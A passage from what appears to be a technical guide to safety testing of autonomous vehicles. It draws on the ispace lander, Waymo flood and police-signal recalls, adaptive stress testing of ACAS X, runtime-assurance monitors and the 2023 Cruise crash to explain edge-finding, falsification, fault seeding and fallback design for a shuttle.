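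ispace should have anticipated the rim. The original target was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing site to Atlas Crater to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Another company, Draper, supplied the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace because the flaw came from requirements that ispace had set.

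It was reasonable to assume that the ground height would change only gradually on the plain. When the site moved, nobody seems to have asked what else depended on the plain.

### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood carried the car off and that Waymo suspended its service in the city.

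Four days later Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. According to the filing, the defect is that a car may slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The filing does not give a cause. The software may have misjudged the depth, or it may have had no rule to stop when the depth was uncertain. As in Tempe, the system would have passed a test of detection alone.

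Heavy rain is not unusual in San Antonio. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* says that two flash flood warnings were in effect the day this rain fell, and that the airport received 4.42 inches (112 mm), making it the third-wettest April day on record there. The fleet also had extensive driving experience. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* mentions Waymo data from 170 million fully autonomous miles.

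On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed its ODD by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that a final remedy was still under development. The restriction is a sensible stopgap, but it works only where somebody can predict the flooding. If a water main burst on a dry day, the same software would still have to decide whether to drive into the water.

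A car can also be too cautious. FOX 7 Austin reports that in early May a Waymo stopped at some water and blocked a street in Austin, while human drivers in the next lane drove through without trouble. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays a similar report of several stalled cars, but the water in that city was three feet (0.9 m) deep in places. Stopping there may well have been right, though a stalled car still blocks the road.

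A flood test for the shuttle should therefore specify what it must do in both shallow and deep water, such as crossing 2 cm and stopping for 20 cm. The team can fill a dip in the track to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 cm and repeat each depth at several approach speeds, since Waymo's defect appeared only on faster roads. The team should also vary how the water looks, because muddy water hides the bottom and still water reflects the sky.

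### Finding the edge

The basic procedure is to change one condition gradually, holding everything else constant, until performance collapses. For grip, the team could start with a few widely spaced values between 0.7 and 0.2. If the shuttle passes at one value and fails at the next, the team tests halfway between them and keeps halving the gap. Six halvings would narrow the whole range to less than 0.01, whereas a full sweep in steps of 0.01 would take 51 runs. These counts assume one run per value, but in practice each value needs several.

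Halving finds only one edge, so it can miss others. Written braking rules probably have just one edge on a slippery road, but a trained model may have more, as with Koopman's damp road. The widely spaced values at the start partly protect against missing an edge, and it is worth adding more of them for trained models.

After the shuttle fails, the team should return the condition to its original level, in the same run if possible. If the controller recovers at the point where it failed, the failure has not changed its internal state. If it still fails in conditions it handled earlier, its state has changed, as happened with the lander, which kept rejecting a working sensor. A test programme that restarts the software before every run would never show this.

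Restarting hides a second problem. Suppose the developers cap the shuttle at 7.9 m/s and add a grip check that briefly applies the brakes as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle at 20 m. If the road is slippery, the shuttle brakes fully at once and just stops in time. If the road is dry, it waits until the obstacle is 10 m away and then brakes at a comfortable 3.5 m/s², stopping about a metre short. It therefore passes tests on both dry asphalt and leaves. But if the road is dry at the check and leaf-covered for the last 10 m, the shuttle still waits to brake and hits the obstacle at 4.8 m/s. This collision can't happen in a test with constant grip, so the team needs to change conditions during runs as well as between them.

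| Condition | Between runs | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Load | empty to full in four steps | twelve passengers get on at one stop |
| Steering delay | 0.3 to 0.9 s in steps of 0.1 s | delay jumps as a crowd loads the computer |
| Grip | μ from 0.7 down to 0.2 | dry road turns to leaves halfway through a stop |
| Water | 2 to 40 cm in a dip | dip fills between two laps |

The lander needed this kind of test too, because the failure appeared only when the ground beneath it changed during the descent. A simulation that began inside the crater, with the estimate already matched to the sensor, would probably have ended in a soft landing.

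### When to reopen the register

The team should review the assumption register whenever the site, season, route or software changes. They need to check whether each row's assumption still holds in the new conditions, and repeat the row's test if they can't tell. Moving the shuttle to a loop past the hospital, for example, could affect the rows for grip, detection distance and radio coverage. Some changes aren't the operator's decision, such as freeway work zones, which can appear overnight and were the subject of another Waymo recall.

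Software changes are easy to approve too quickly because each team tests only its own. Suppose the perception team adds a detector that raises the steering delay from 0.3 to 0.5 s. With k = 2, kd becomes 1.0 and the shuttle steers acceptably. The control team raises k to 3.5 for sharper cornering and tests it with the old delay, which gives a kd of 1.05. Both teams report a pass. In the combined release kd is 1.75, and the shuttle swings out of its lane. If the register had listed "steering delay is at most 0.3 s" with the control team's name beside it, the perception team's change would have gone to the control team, which relied on the old value.

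### Robots that adapt to disturbances

A controller that replans might cope with changes that nobody entered in a register. In *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (2019), Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues built a simulated indoor robot that could change its route and switch to lower-power settings. It learned each setting's power use from a limited number of measurements. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had not built the robot, then tested it by blocking corridors and suddenly changing the battery level during missions.

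Each test consisted of three runs. In the first, nothing disturbed the robot. In the second, the disturbance occurred and the robot followed a simple rule, going to the nearest charging station when its battery was low. In the third, the disturbance occurred and the robot could adapt. A test counted only if the robot finished the first run, which showed that the mission was possible, and failed to finish the second, which showed that the disturbance was severe enough to matter. Of more than 280 tests, 120 met both conditions.

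In about 18 per cent of the obstacle tests, the adapting robot finished only part of its mission, but more than it did under the simple rule. It did worse than the simple rule in about 9 per cent. Valid battery tests were hard to design because too much drain shut down any robot, and too little let the one using the simple rule finish. The adapting robot passed most of the few valid tests.

The two control runs are worth copying. Without them, a shuttle team can't tell whether its controller adapted well or the disturbance was trivial. But the rule for counting tests discards every case in which the simple robot finished, so the results omit any mission that failed only because the robot adapted. Safety testers should keep those cases and examine them first.

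The designers also knew in advance that batteries would drain and corridors would close, and they had given the robot a separate check for each. The evaluators chose only the time, place and severity. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how the robot would handle a third kind of disturbance. With about a thousand settings to choose from, planning took around 10 seconds if the plan allowed one change of settings and over 100 if it allowed two. Jamshidi and colleagues cut this to under 10 seconds by giving the planner only the best settings, up to 180 of them, but a shuttle would still have to stop before it began planning.

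Interest in the approach continues. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, holds that control systems must respond to new threats that nobody specified beforehand. It also calls for new forms of certification for systems in which perception and control are closely intertwined. Both are research goals, and neither gives testers a method they can use today.

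For now, a team can limit how far each gain may move and test the shuttle with the gains fixed at their extremes. With two gains, there are only four combinations to test. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. In one of the runs by Rohrs and colleagues, the system became violently unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that a linear analysis had found stable, so the team also has to run the shuttle with adaptation switched on for as long as possible.

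## Searching simulations for failures nobody listed

A tester who varies grip, load or water depth has to think of each condition first, but in a simulator a computer can choose the conditions. The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every condition at random from a model of how often it occurs and simulates the shuttle under those conditions. This is very slow for a controller that already works well.

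Suppose the shuttle fails with probability p in each run. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If p is one in a million, the team needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator would take almost three years and a hundred simulators about ten days. The team could then expect about three examples to study, and would have to repeat the runs after changing the software. In most of the runs, the shuttle would drive along a dry path without incident.

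### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification is an automatic search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. A result of "pass" or "fail" gives such a search no direction, so the team first turns the requirement into a number that falls as the shuttle comes closer to violating it. If the shuttle must stay at least 1 m from any person, the number is

$$r = \min_t \,\text{distance}(t) - 1 \text{ m}$$

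and a negative value means a violation. In the four runs below, a person steps onto the path ahead of the shuttle and stands still. The search can change how far ahead the person appears and how much grip the road has.

| Run | Person appears at | Grip μ | Closest distance | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 m | 0.60 | 8.5 m | +7.5 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 0.60 | 6.5 m | +5.5 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 0.70 | 7.7 m | +6.7 m |
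| 4 | 20 m | 0.35 | 0.4 m | −0.6 m |

The number falls in run 2, so the search keeps the shorter distance. It rises in run 3, so the search reverses direction and tries less grip. Run 4 violates the requirement, although the shuttle touches nobody and the grip is still within its ODD. The first three runs all pass, so pass/fail results alone could not have guided the search.

Researchers call this number robustness. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the common ways of minimising it. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts robustness for untried inputs, then tries the most promising one. A genetic algorithm combines and alters the inputs from the most dangerous runs so far. Either method can settle on inputs that give slightly lower robustness than similar ones and miss a real failure elsewhere,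 so restarting the search from several points helps.

Elimelech and colleagues also tested their own method on a simulated car, with a neural network using images to steer it around scattered obstacles. Their search changes some obstacles in a scene it has already simulated, then reruns the simulation only from the moment the car would have detected the change. They ran each of eight search algorithms 20 times and measured the average effort needed to find a scene that made the car fail. The table shows results for four of the algorithms.

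| Search | Scenes tried | Calls to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Best version of the new method | 89 | 4,524 |

The new method needed about 60 per cent fewer controller calls than random search. That is a useful reduction, but this controller failed in roughly one random scene in 180, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs. The genetic algorithm tried slightly more scenes than random search, even though a measure of closeness to failure guided it.

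### Rewarding likely failures

A search for the lowest number may return a bizarre failure, such as a cyclist who turns round and rides straight at the shuttle. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain, a learning program called an agent plays against the system under test. The agent controls the disturbances, meaning anything random in the environment, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other people. A run has four steps:

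1. The agent chooses a disturbance for the next moment, such as a cyclist drifting slightly to the left.
2. The simulator advances by one time step, and the shuttle responds.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so an unlikely choice costs it more.
4. When the run ends, the agent receives a fixed reward R if the shuttle failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not.

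Over many repetitions, the agent learns which sequences earn the highest total. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in failure.

Suppose the shuttle can hit a cyclist in two ways. The cyclist can swerve violently, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or three mild disturbances can occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20, for a combined probability of 1 in 8,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −11.5 for the swerve and −9.0 for the three disturbances, so the agent learns to prefer the mild disturbances, which are also the more useful failure to fix.

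If R is zero, an uneventful run in which the shuttle misses the cyclist by 2 m scores about −2, which is better than either collision, so the agent would learn to avoid collisions. The team has to raise R or give the miss distance more weight until every collision scores higher than every miss.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. The search builds a tree of disturbance sequences and returns more often to branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. The agent doesn't need access to the controller's internals. It can choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and reusing those seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which makes it easier to fix.

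### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with starting positions drawn from a model based on US radar data, and found failures in 18. In a separate comparison, they gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation equal computing time. Monte Carlo found no failures with any time budget they tried.

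The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the encounters were ones likely to bring the aircraft close together and the agent was designed to make them collide. In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot's aircraft was by then below the other, so the commanded climb took it towards the other aircraft.

In another 100 encounters, each with three aircraft, the search found 25 failures. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb, and the system commanded the same vertical rate for all of them, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the agent found it without that information, which is good evidence for the method.

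The same approach can compare two systems by rewarding the agent when one fails and the other does not. ACAS X was meant to replace an older system called TCAS. Out of 27,000 paths in each direction, the search found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall, but an average safety score would have hidden the failures that TCAS avoided.

A large number of failures can be misleading, because many may share one cause. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. In 5,000 runs, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures and plain Monte Carlo found 5. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly. Once the search had found a weakness, it kept returning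 to it. A team should therefore group failures by cause before counting them, and restart the search after fixing or blocking each cause.

### From a failure to a failure rate

Knowing how the shuttle can fail doesn't tell the team how often it will. Importance sampling estimates the rate without millions of runs. The team deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

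$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability in service}}{\text{probability in the simulation}}$$

Suppose the path is slippery on 1 real trip in 1,000, but the team makes it slippery in half of 10,000 simulated trips. The shuttle fails on 50 of the slippery trips and none of the dry ones. Each slippery trip has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one failure in 100,000 trips. With ordinary random simulation, about ten trips would have been slippery, and the team would probably have seen no failures.

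The estimate depends on how often trips are really slippery. If 1 in 100 are, rather than 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times as high. The choice of conditions to oversample also matters. Moss and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous inputs found so far. It found 24 failures, more than plain Monte Carlo, but after weighting, these failures were so improbable that they would practically never occur in service.

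### Crashes the vehicle could not avoid

A search that controls other road users can always cause a collision. The shuttle needs 12.3 m to stop on dry asphalt, so it will hit a simulated pedestrian who steps out 5 m ahead, whatever the software does. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of this from published search tools. In one analysis, other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents that a tool had generated. In another, where the other vehicles started at random and kept a constant speed, they were responsible for all 1,109 accidents.

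The usual remedy is to discard a failure if no safe response was possible. But if the check starts when the sensors detect the obstacle, it would wrongly discard the failure of the shuttle on wet leaves, which is already going too fast to stop by then. The check therefore has to start well before the obstacle appears and determine whether any reasonable speed would have prevented the failure.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the hardest case a vehicle can still handle from its acceleration and braking. For example, if a car needs 4 seconds to reach a merge point and traffic on the main road travels at 15 m/s, the car can safely go first only if the nearest vehicle is at least 60 m from that point. The car also needs enough room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. If either condition fails, it should wait.

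Li and colleagues applied this to eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate steps for perception and planning, and four were end-to-end models. They tested each on four types of scenario: a merge, a lane change, an intersection with yield signs and an intersection with traffic lights. In these scenarios, they varied the distances to an approaching vehicle and to a stationary one ahead. In the table, "went when it should have waited" means the autopilot overestimated its ability to get through first.

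| Autopilot | Went when it should have waited, merge | Went when it should have waited, yield signs | Failed an easier case after passing a harder one, worst scenario type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | 61.2% | none found |
| Carla (modular) | 9.0% | 47.5% | none found |
| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 58.1% | none found |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1% | 65.5% | 3.8% |
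| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | 60.3% | 7.3% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5% | unsafe from both starting states | 4.9% |

These percentages are shares of deliberately difficult test cases, so they are not crash rates, and the autopilots are not the software in commercial robotaxis. The last column is the most worrying for a tester, because many test programmes assume that a vehicle that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. All four end-to-end models passed a hard case but failed an easier one in at least one scenario type, as did Apollo during lane changes.

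Small, irrelevant changes could also alter an autopilot's decision. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 m away, but when Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind that one, at 45 m, it waited for both. Earlier work they cite found that some autopilots passed a scenario but failed it when the whole scene was rotated on the map.

A search for only the hardest cases will miss such failures. The shuttle team should spend part of its simulation time on easy cases chosen at random, and repeat some passed runs with the scene rotated or an irrelevant vehicle added. It should score progress as well as safety, because Autoware, MILE and Transfuser did not move in any lane-change set-up tested, and a test that checked only for collisions would have passed them.

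### An officer out of sight

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their behaviour at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then temporarily obstructed, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, which "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped, lost sight of the officer, and moved off, but neither explains why the software let it move.

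Each event is ordinary, but the failure occurs only if the car sees the officer's signal and then loses sight of the officer. A covering array could combine "officer present" with "view blocked", but a run where something hides the officer from the start would not reproduce the failure.

Random simulation could find the sequence if the simulator contained officers and vans that drive in front of them, but both would have to appear at the right moment. Falsification would have trouble using its usual measure, the car's distance from other traffic, because that distance doesn't indicate whether a stationary car is about to move. A search for collisions would also pass many runs in which the car moves off too early but hits nobody. A better requirement is that the car must stay still from a stop signal until somebody releases it.

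Adaptive stress testing suits the problem best, because the agent builds a sequence step by step and a van crossing an intersection is a likely event. But the agent gets little guidance until the car first moves. The team could guide it with a signal that changes earlier, such as the software's estimate that the officer still wants the car to wait. This requires access to the controller's internals.

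Once somebody has thought of hiding the officer, a tester doesn't need a clever search and could simply hide the officer for 0 to 5 seconds in half-second steps, which takes eleven runs. An earlier Waymo recall might have prompted the idea. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again before it had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. After one such failure, a test team could list everything the vehicle stops for and check what happens when each item goes out of view.

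### Testing the test programme

A search may find no failures because the controller is good or because the search is poor at finding them. A team can tell which by seeding faults, where someone outside the test team secretly adds known faults to a copy of the software and counts how many the search detects.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, used this method to compare two ways of generating tests. They built a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road network, and put 20 faults into its software. They used only 7 of these in the comparison, because the car already had so many faults of its own that the other 13 would have been hard to detect reliably.

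Two test generators had the same computing time. One made road maps at random. The other was designed for high situation coverage, the share of all defined types of situation that the tests include. Hawkins and Alexander defined 216 types, using six levels for each of three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target. The second generator discarded any map whose type it had already tested.

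| Measure | Random maps | Coverage-guided maps |
|---|---|---|
| Types of situation tested | 36% | about 80% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults revealed per map | 4.50 | 5.05 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 20% | about 27% |

Covering more than twice as many types of situation made almost no difference to the result. Coverage helped most with two faults that appeared only during overtaking. The small overall difference is weak evidence against situation coverage, because the faults were too easy to find, but stronger evidence against using a coverage percentage to predict how many faults a programme will find.

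The rule for counting a fault as found was also too loose. About a third of runs had an accident even with no seeded fault active, so the system could count a harmless fault as found because of an accident that would have happened anyway. A shuttle team can avoid this by running each scenario with and without the fault, using the same random seeds, and counting the fault as found only if the scenario fails with it and passes without it.

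The seeded faults should be hard to find, and past accidents are a good source of them. The shuttle team could make its software discard an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did, or reject every sudden change in a sensor reading, as ispace's lander did. The team could also make the software drop a stop signal two seconds after the person who gave it goes out of view. If the programme finds 15 out of 20 such faults, it has missed a quarter of them. It may well have missed a larger share of the natural faults, since nobody designed the tests with those in mind.

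### What the simulator leaves out

A search algorithm can find failures only under conditions the simulator can represent. If the simulator always sets grip to 0.7, for example, a better algorithm won't reveal the danger of wet leaves. The team should therefore go through the assumption register row by row and check whether the simulator can make each assumption false. If it can't, the team has to test that assumption some other way.

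Details missing from a simulator can also create failures that would be less likely in reality. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which an aircraft suddenly manoeuvred towards another. Real pilots would have received an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator left out, so such manoeuvres are even rarer than its model predicted. The simulator also gave the aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not show the effects of noisy sensors or hesitant pilots.

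Generative models can add missing conditions without an engineer building each one by hand. A world model is a neural network that generates the scene, often as camera images, and updates it in response to the vehicle's actions. An engineer can request an officer in heavy rain and get a scene to test in. This is more promising for unusual appearances than for unusual sequences. An officer who passes behind a van may not reappear if the model doesn't keep track of hidden objects, which would make the test useless for the failure Waymo had. Generated scenes also have no reliable probabilities, so adaptive stress testing cannot be used to identify which failures are likely. The training footage contains few rare events, and a model may show a flood convincingly while getting the depth or force of the water wrong.

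The team has to compare any simulator with the real shuttle. Suppose the simulator assumes that braking starts after 0.5 seconds, but on the track it takes 0.6. Every real stop from 10 m/s is then 1 m longer than the simulated one. A run that met the 1 m requirement with half a metre to spare in simulation would miss it by half a metre on the track. The team can correct the simulator once it has measured the real delay. Until then, it should treat any simulated run with less than 1 m to spare as a possible failure.

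Simulated failures also need to be confirmed. Moss and colleagues note that each failure they found would have to be run on the full flight management system before anyone could judge its effect on a flight. The shuttle team can group its failures by cause and repeat one from each group on the track, with a soft dummy in place of the person. If a failure is too dangerous to stage, the team can feed the simulated sensor data into the shuttle's real computer and record the commands it sends to the brakes.

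The track runs should include some scenarios that the shuttle passed in simulation, especially those it barely passed. Repeating only the failures will show a team where its simulator is too pessimistic, but not where it is too optimistic, which is the kind of error that can get a dangerous shuttle certified.

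## Testing the fallback: stopping, handing over and asking for help

However long a team searches, the shuttle will eventually meet something that was not in any register, prop store or simulator. It must then rely on its fallback, which is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task. The shuttle has to detect that something is wrong, choose a response, carry it out in time, and stay safe afterwards. A team needs to test all four steps because a fallback can itself cause harm.

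### Detecting the problem

The easiest problem to detect is that the shuttle has crossed a measurable limit. If the ODD allows 5 mm of rain per hour and the rain sensor reads 6, a runtime monitor can act on the difference. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit monitoring, because a formula defines which states are acceptable. Where nobody can write such a formula, an implicit monitor projects the vehicle's path and checks whether the vehicle would stay within its constraints.

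Both types depend on the vehicle's sensors and software detecting the condition. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In an earlier incident, a passenger said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. A test team should therefore take the shuttle across each ODD limit and record whether it responds and how late it does so.

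Other monitors check the controller itself, such as the out-of-distribution scores used for strange obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues tried another, called a watchdog, on a small satellite whose neural network controlled where a sensor pointed. The sensor had to stay within 30° of its target and at least 45° from the Sun. Using simulated runs, they fitted a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether it will meet both requirements. On data from the flight, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite missed its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The watchdog's separate outlier score stayed low throughout, so an alarm based only on unfamiliar conditions would have given no warning.

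The falling prediction gave almost six minutes of warning, but the controller was working correctly. It turned the sensor away from the target because the Sun was getting too close. A fallback triggered by that prediction could have interrupted a correct manoeuvre. The team should test a monitor on runs where performance drops for a good reason, as well as on runs where the controller is failing.

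Language models might recognise odd situations that a simpler monitor misses, but the trials described earlier suggest using them only after a faster monitor has stopped the shuttle. The team could then let a language model keep the shuttle stationary or call an operator, but not restart it. With that limit, the model's mistakes would cause delays but could not set the shuttle moving towards somebody.

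### A simple controller in reserve

The standard design for taking control away from a failing controller is called Simplex, or more generally runtime assurance. As Tsai and Hariri describe it, a high-performance controller does the normal work, and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is threatened. A runtime monitor determines when to switch. For the shuttle, the main controller could be a trained model that nobody can fully check. The backup might only brake in a straight line, which engineers can analyse and test thoroughly.

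Koopman and Wagner assign every safety requirement to the monitor and write it as ordinary software, without machine learning. If the monitor catches an error in the main controller, the vehicle may lose mobility but should stay safe. They report significant success with this approach, including a monitor that shut down an unmanned vehicle when it went too fast. They also warn that defining "safe" takes some cleverness. A requirement such as "no person in the path" is harder to check than a speed limit because it depends on detecting the person.

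Wolf (2024) points out in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* that the more sophisticated safety systems rely on the vehicle's own perception, which is often unreliable. If the shuttle's monitor reads the same object list as the main controller, neither will respond to a pedestrian missing from that list. The team can check for this by deleting an object from the main controller's list and seeing whether the monitor still brakes.

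Hobbs and colleagues distinguish switching, where a monitor hands over control completely, from filtering, where it changes an unsafe command as little as possible. If the planner commands 10 m/s on a leafy stretch where the safe maximum is 7.9 m/s, a filter lowers the command to 7.9 and the trip continues. Filtering can be less disruptive, but it needs access to the vehicle's low-level commands. Hobbs and colleagues leave the results of their own safety limits, which they call guardrails, to a later paper.

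### The last moment to switch

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose the shuttle's monitor needs up to 0.1 s to reach its next check, 0.1 s to confirm the result and 0.1 s to transfer control, and the brakes need another 0.2 s to respond. These delays total up to 0.5 s, the delay used in the earlier stopping distances, so the monitor's trigger distance must be at least the full stopping distance, which is 12.3 m on dry asphalt at 10 m/s. If the trigger distance were only 7.3 m, the distance full braking takes, the shuttle could travel 5 m before braking and hit the obstacle at 8.3 m/s.

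The monitor also has no measurement of grip, so it has to assume the lowest value in the ODD, 0.35. The last column below shows how long the main controller has to respond before the monitor overrides it, if an obstacle appears 20 m ahead and the shuttle keeps its speed.

| Speed | Monitor must act at | Time for the main controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 19.6 m | 0.04 s |
| 8 m/s | 13.3 m | 0.8 s |
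| 6 m/s | 8.2 m | 2.0 s |
| 4 m/s | 4.3 m | 3.9 s |

At 10 m/s the monitor would brake hard for almost every obstacle in the path, leaving the main controller nothing to do. At 6 m/s the main controller has two seconds to slow gently or plan a way around an obstacle.

On wet leaves at 10 m/s the shuttle needs 30.5 m to stop, so the last chance to switch to the fallback passes before the obstacle is within sensor range. The monitor therefore has to slow the shuttle as it enters the tree-lined stretch. Wolf describes a similar problem on a highway. One car follows another at a distance that is safe while both are moving. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck, and the car behind is then too close to the truck to stop in time.

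In Tsai and Hariri's simulations of faulty driving plans, a monitor that reacted only to the current mission state activated the fallback about 30 times per run, while one that predicted the mission ahead activated it about 5 times. With the predictive monitor, 52 per cent of runs succeeded when it looked one step ahead, 72 per cent at four steps and 73 per cent at eight. When paired with a learned controller, it raised the success rate from 28 to 75 per cent over 36 runs.

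As the monitor looked further ahead, the share of good commands it wrongly rejected rose from 1 per cent at one step to 8 per cent at four and 11 per cent at six. The share then fell to 2 per cent at eight steps, and such an erratic pattern suggests that these figures come from few runs.

The predictive monitor still had 30 failed runs, and it had already activated the fallback in all of them. Twenty-four involved a failure of basic driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback followed its lane and slowed down, which was often not enough. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining failures mostly reflect the fallback's limited ability to recover. The shuttle team should therefore also test its fallback alone, starting each run in one of the worst states in which the monitor would hand over control.

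### Where to stop

A vehicle's fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal despite the name, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how well the car could still drive. The ranking appears in a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

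| State | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | all driving functions | finish the shift |
| DS2 | driving within stricter limits | finish the trip and return for repair |
| DS3 | pulling over | park at the side of the road |
| DS4 | a secondary driving system | slow gradually and steer away from places such as intersections |
| DS5 | a quick stop | stop in the lane |

Driving further may lead to a better stopping place, but it leaves more time for a second fault. Koopman and Wagner therefore recommend a short "safing mission". A car needs only a few seconds to reach the roadside or stop in its lane. If a second fault occurs on average once every 1,000 hours, it will interrupt a 10-second stop about once in 360,000 times and a 20-minute drive to the depot about once in 3,000. Those odds assume that the two faults are unrelated, but water that has disabled the camera, for example,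 may soon reach other electronics.

The ranking covers malfunctions, and Cruise had separate rules for what a car should do after a collision.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The timeline combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's analysis.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
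|---|---|
| −0.78 | she lands in the car's lane, 6.55 m from the point of impact; braking now would still avoid her |
| −0.25 | the car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | the car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | the car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | the car starts to pull over |
| within 5 | remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | a mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state |
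| 8.8 | the car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent identifies the root cause of the second movement as the software misclassifying the crash as a side collision. Because of this error, the software selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. If either error had been absent, the car would probably have stayed where it was, so testing one error at a time could have missed the danger.

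Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. He wants a vehicle that has been in a collision to stay still until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, is unambiguous. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. Leaving a traffic lane is usually desirable, but the benefit is small compared with the harm of driving over somebody. Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system, and NHTSA (2023) describes the defect as an attempt to pull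 over after a crash.

Cruise paid for the investigation, and the published version is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the main report had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. These are reasons for some caution about Exponent's view that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Exponent's statement that an attentive driver would not have continued without investigating is easier to trust because it counts against Cruise.

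### Handing over to a person

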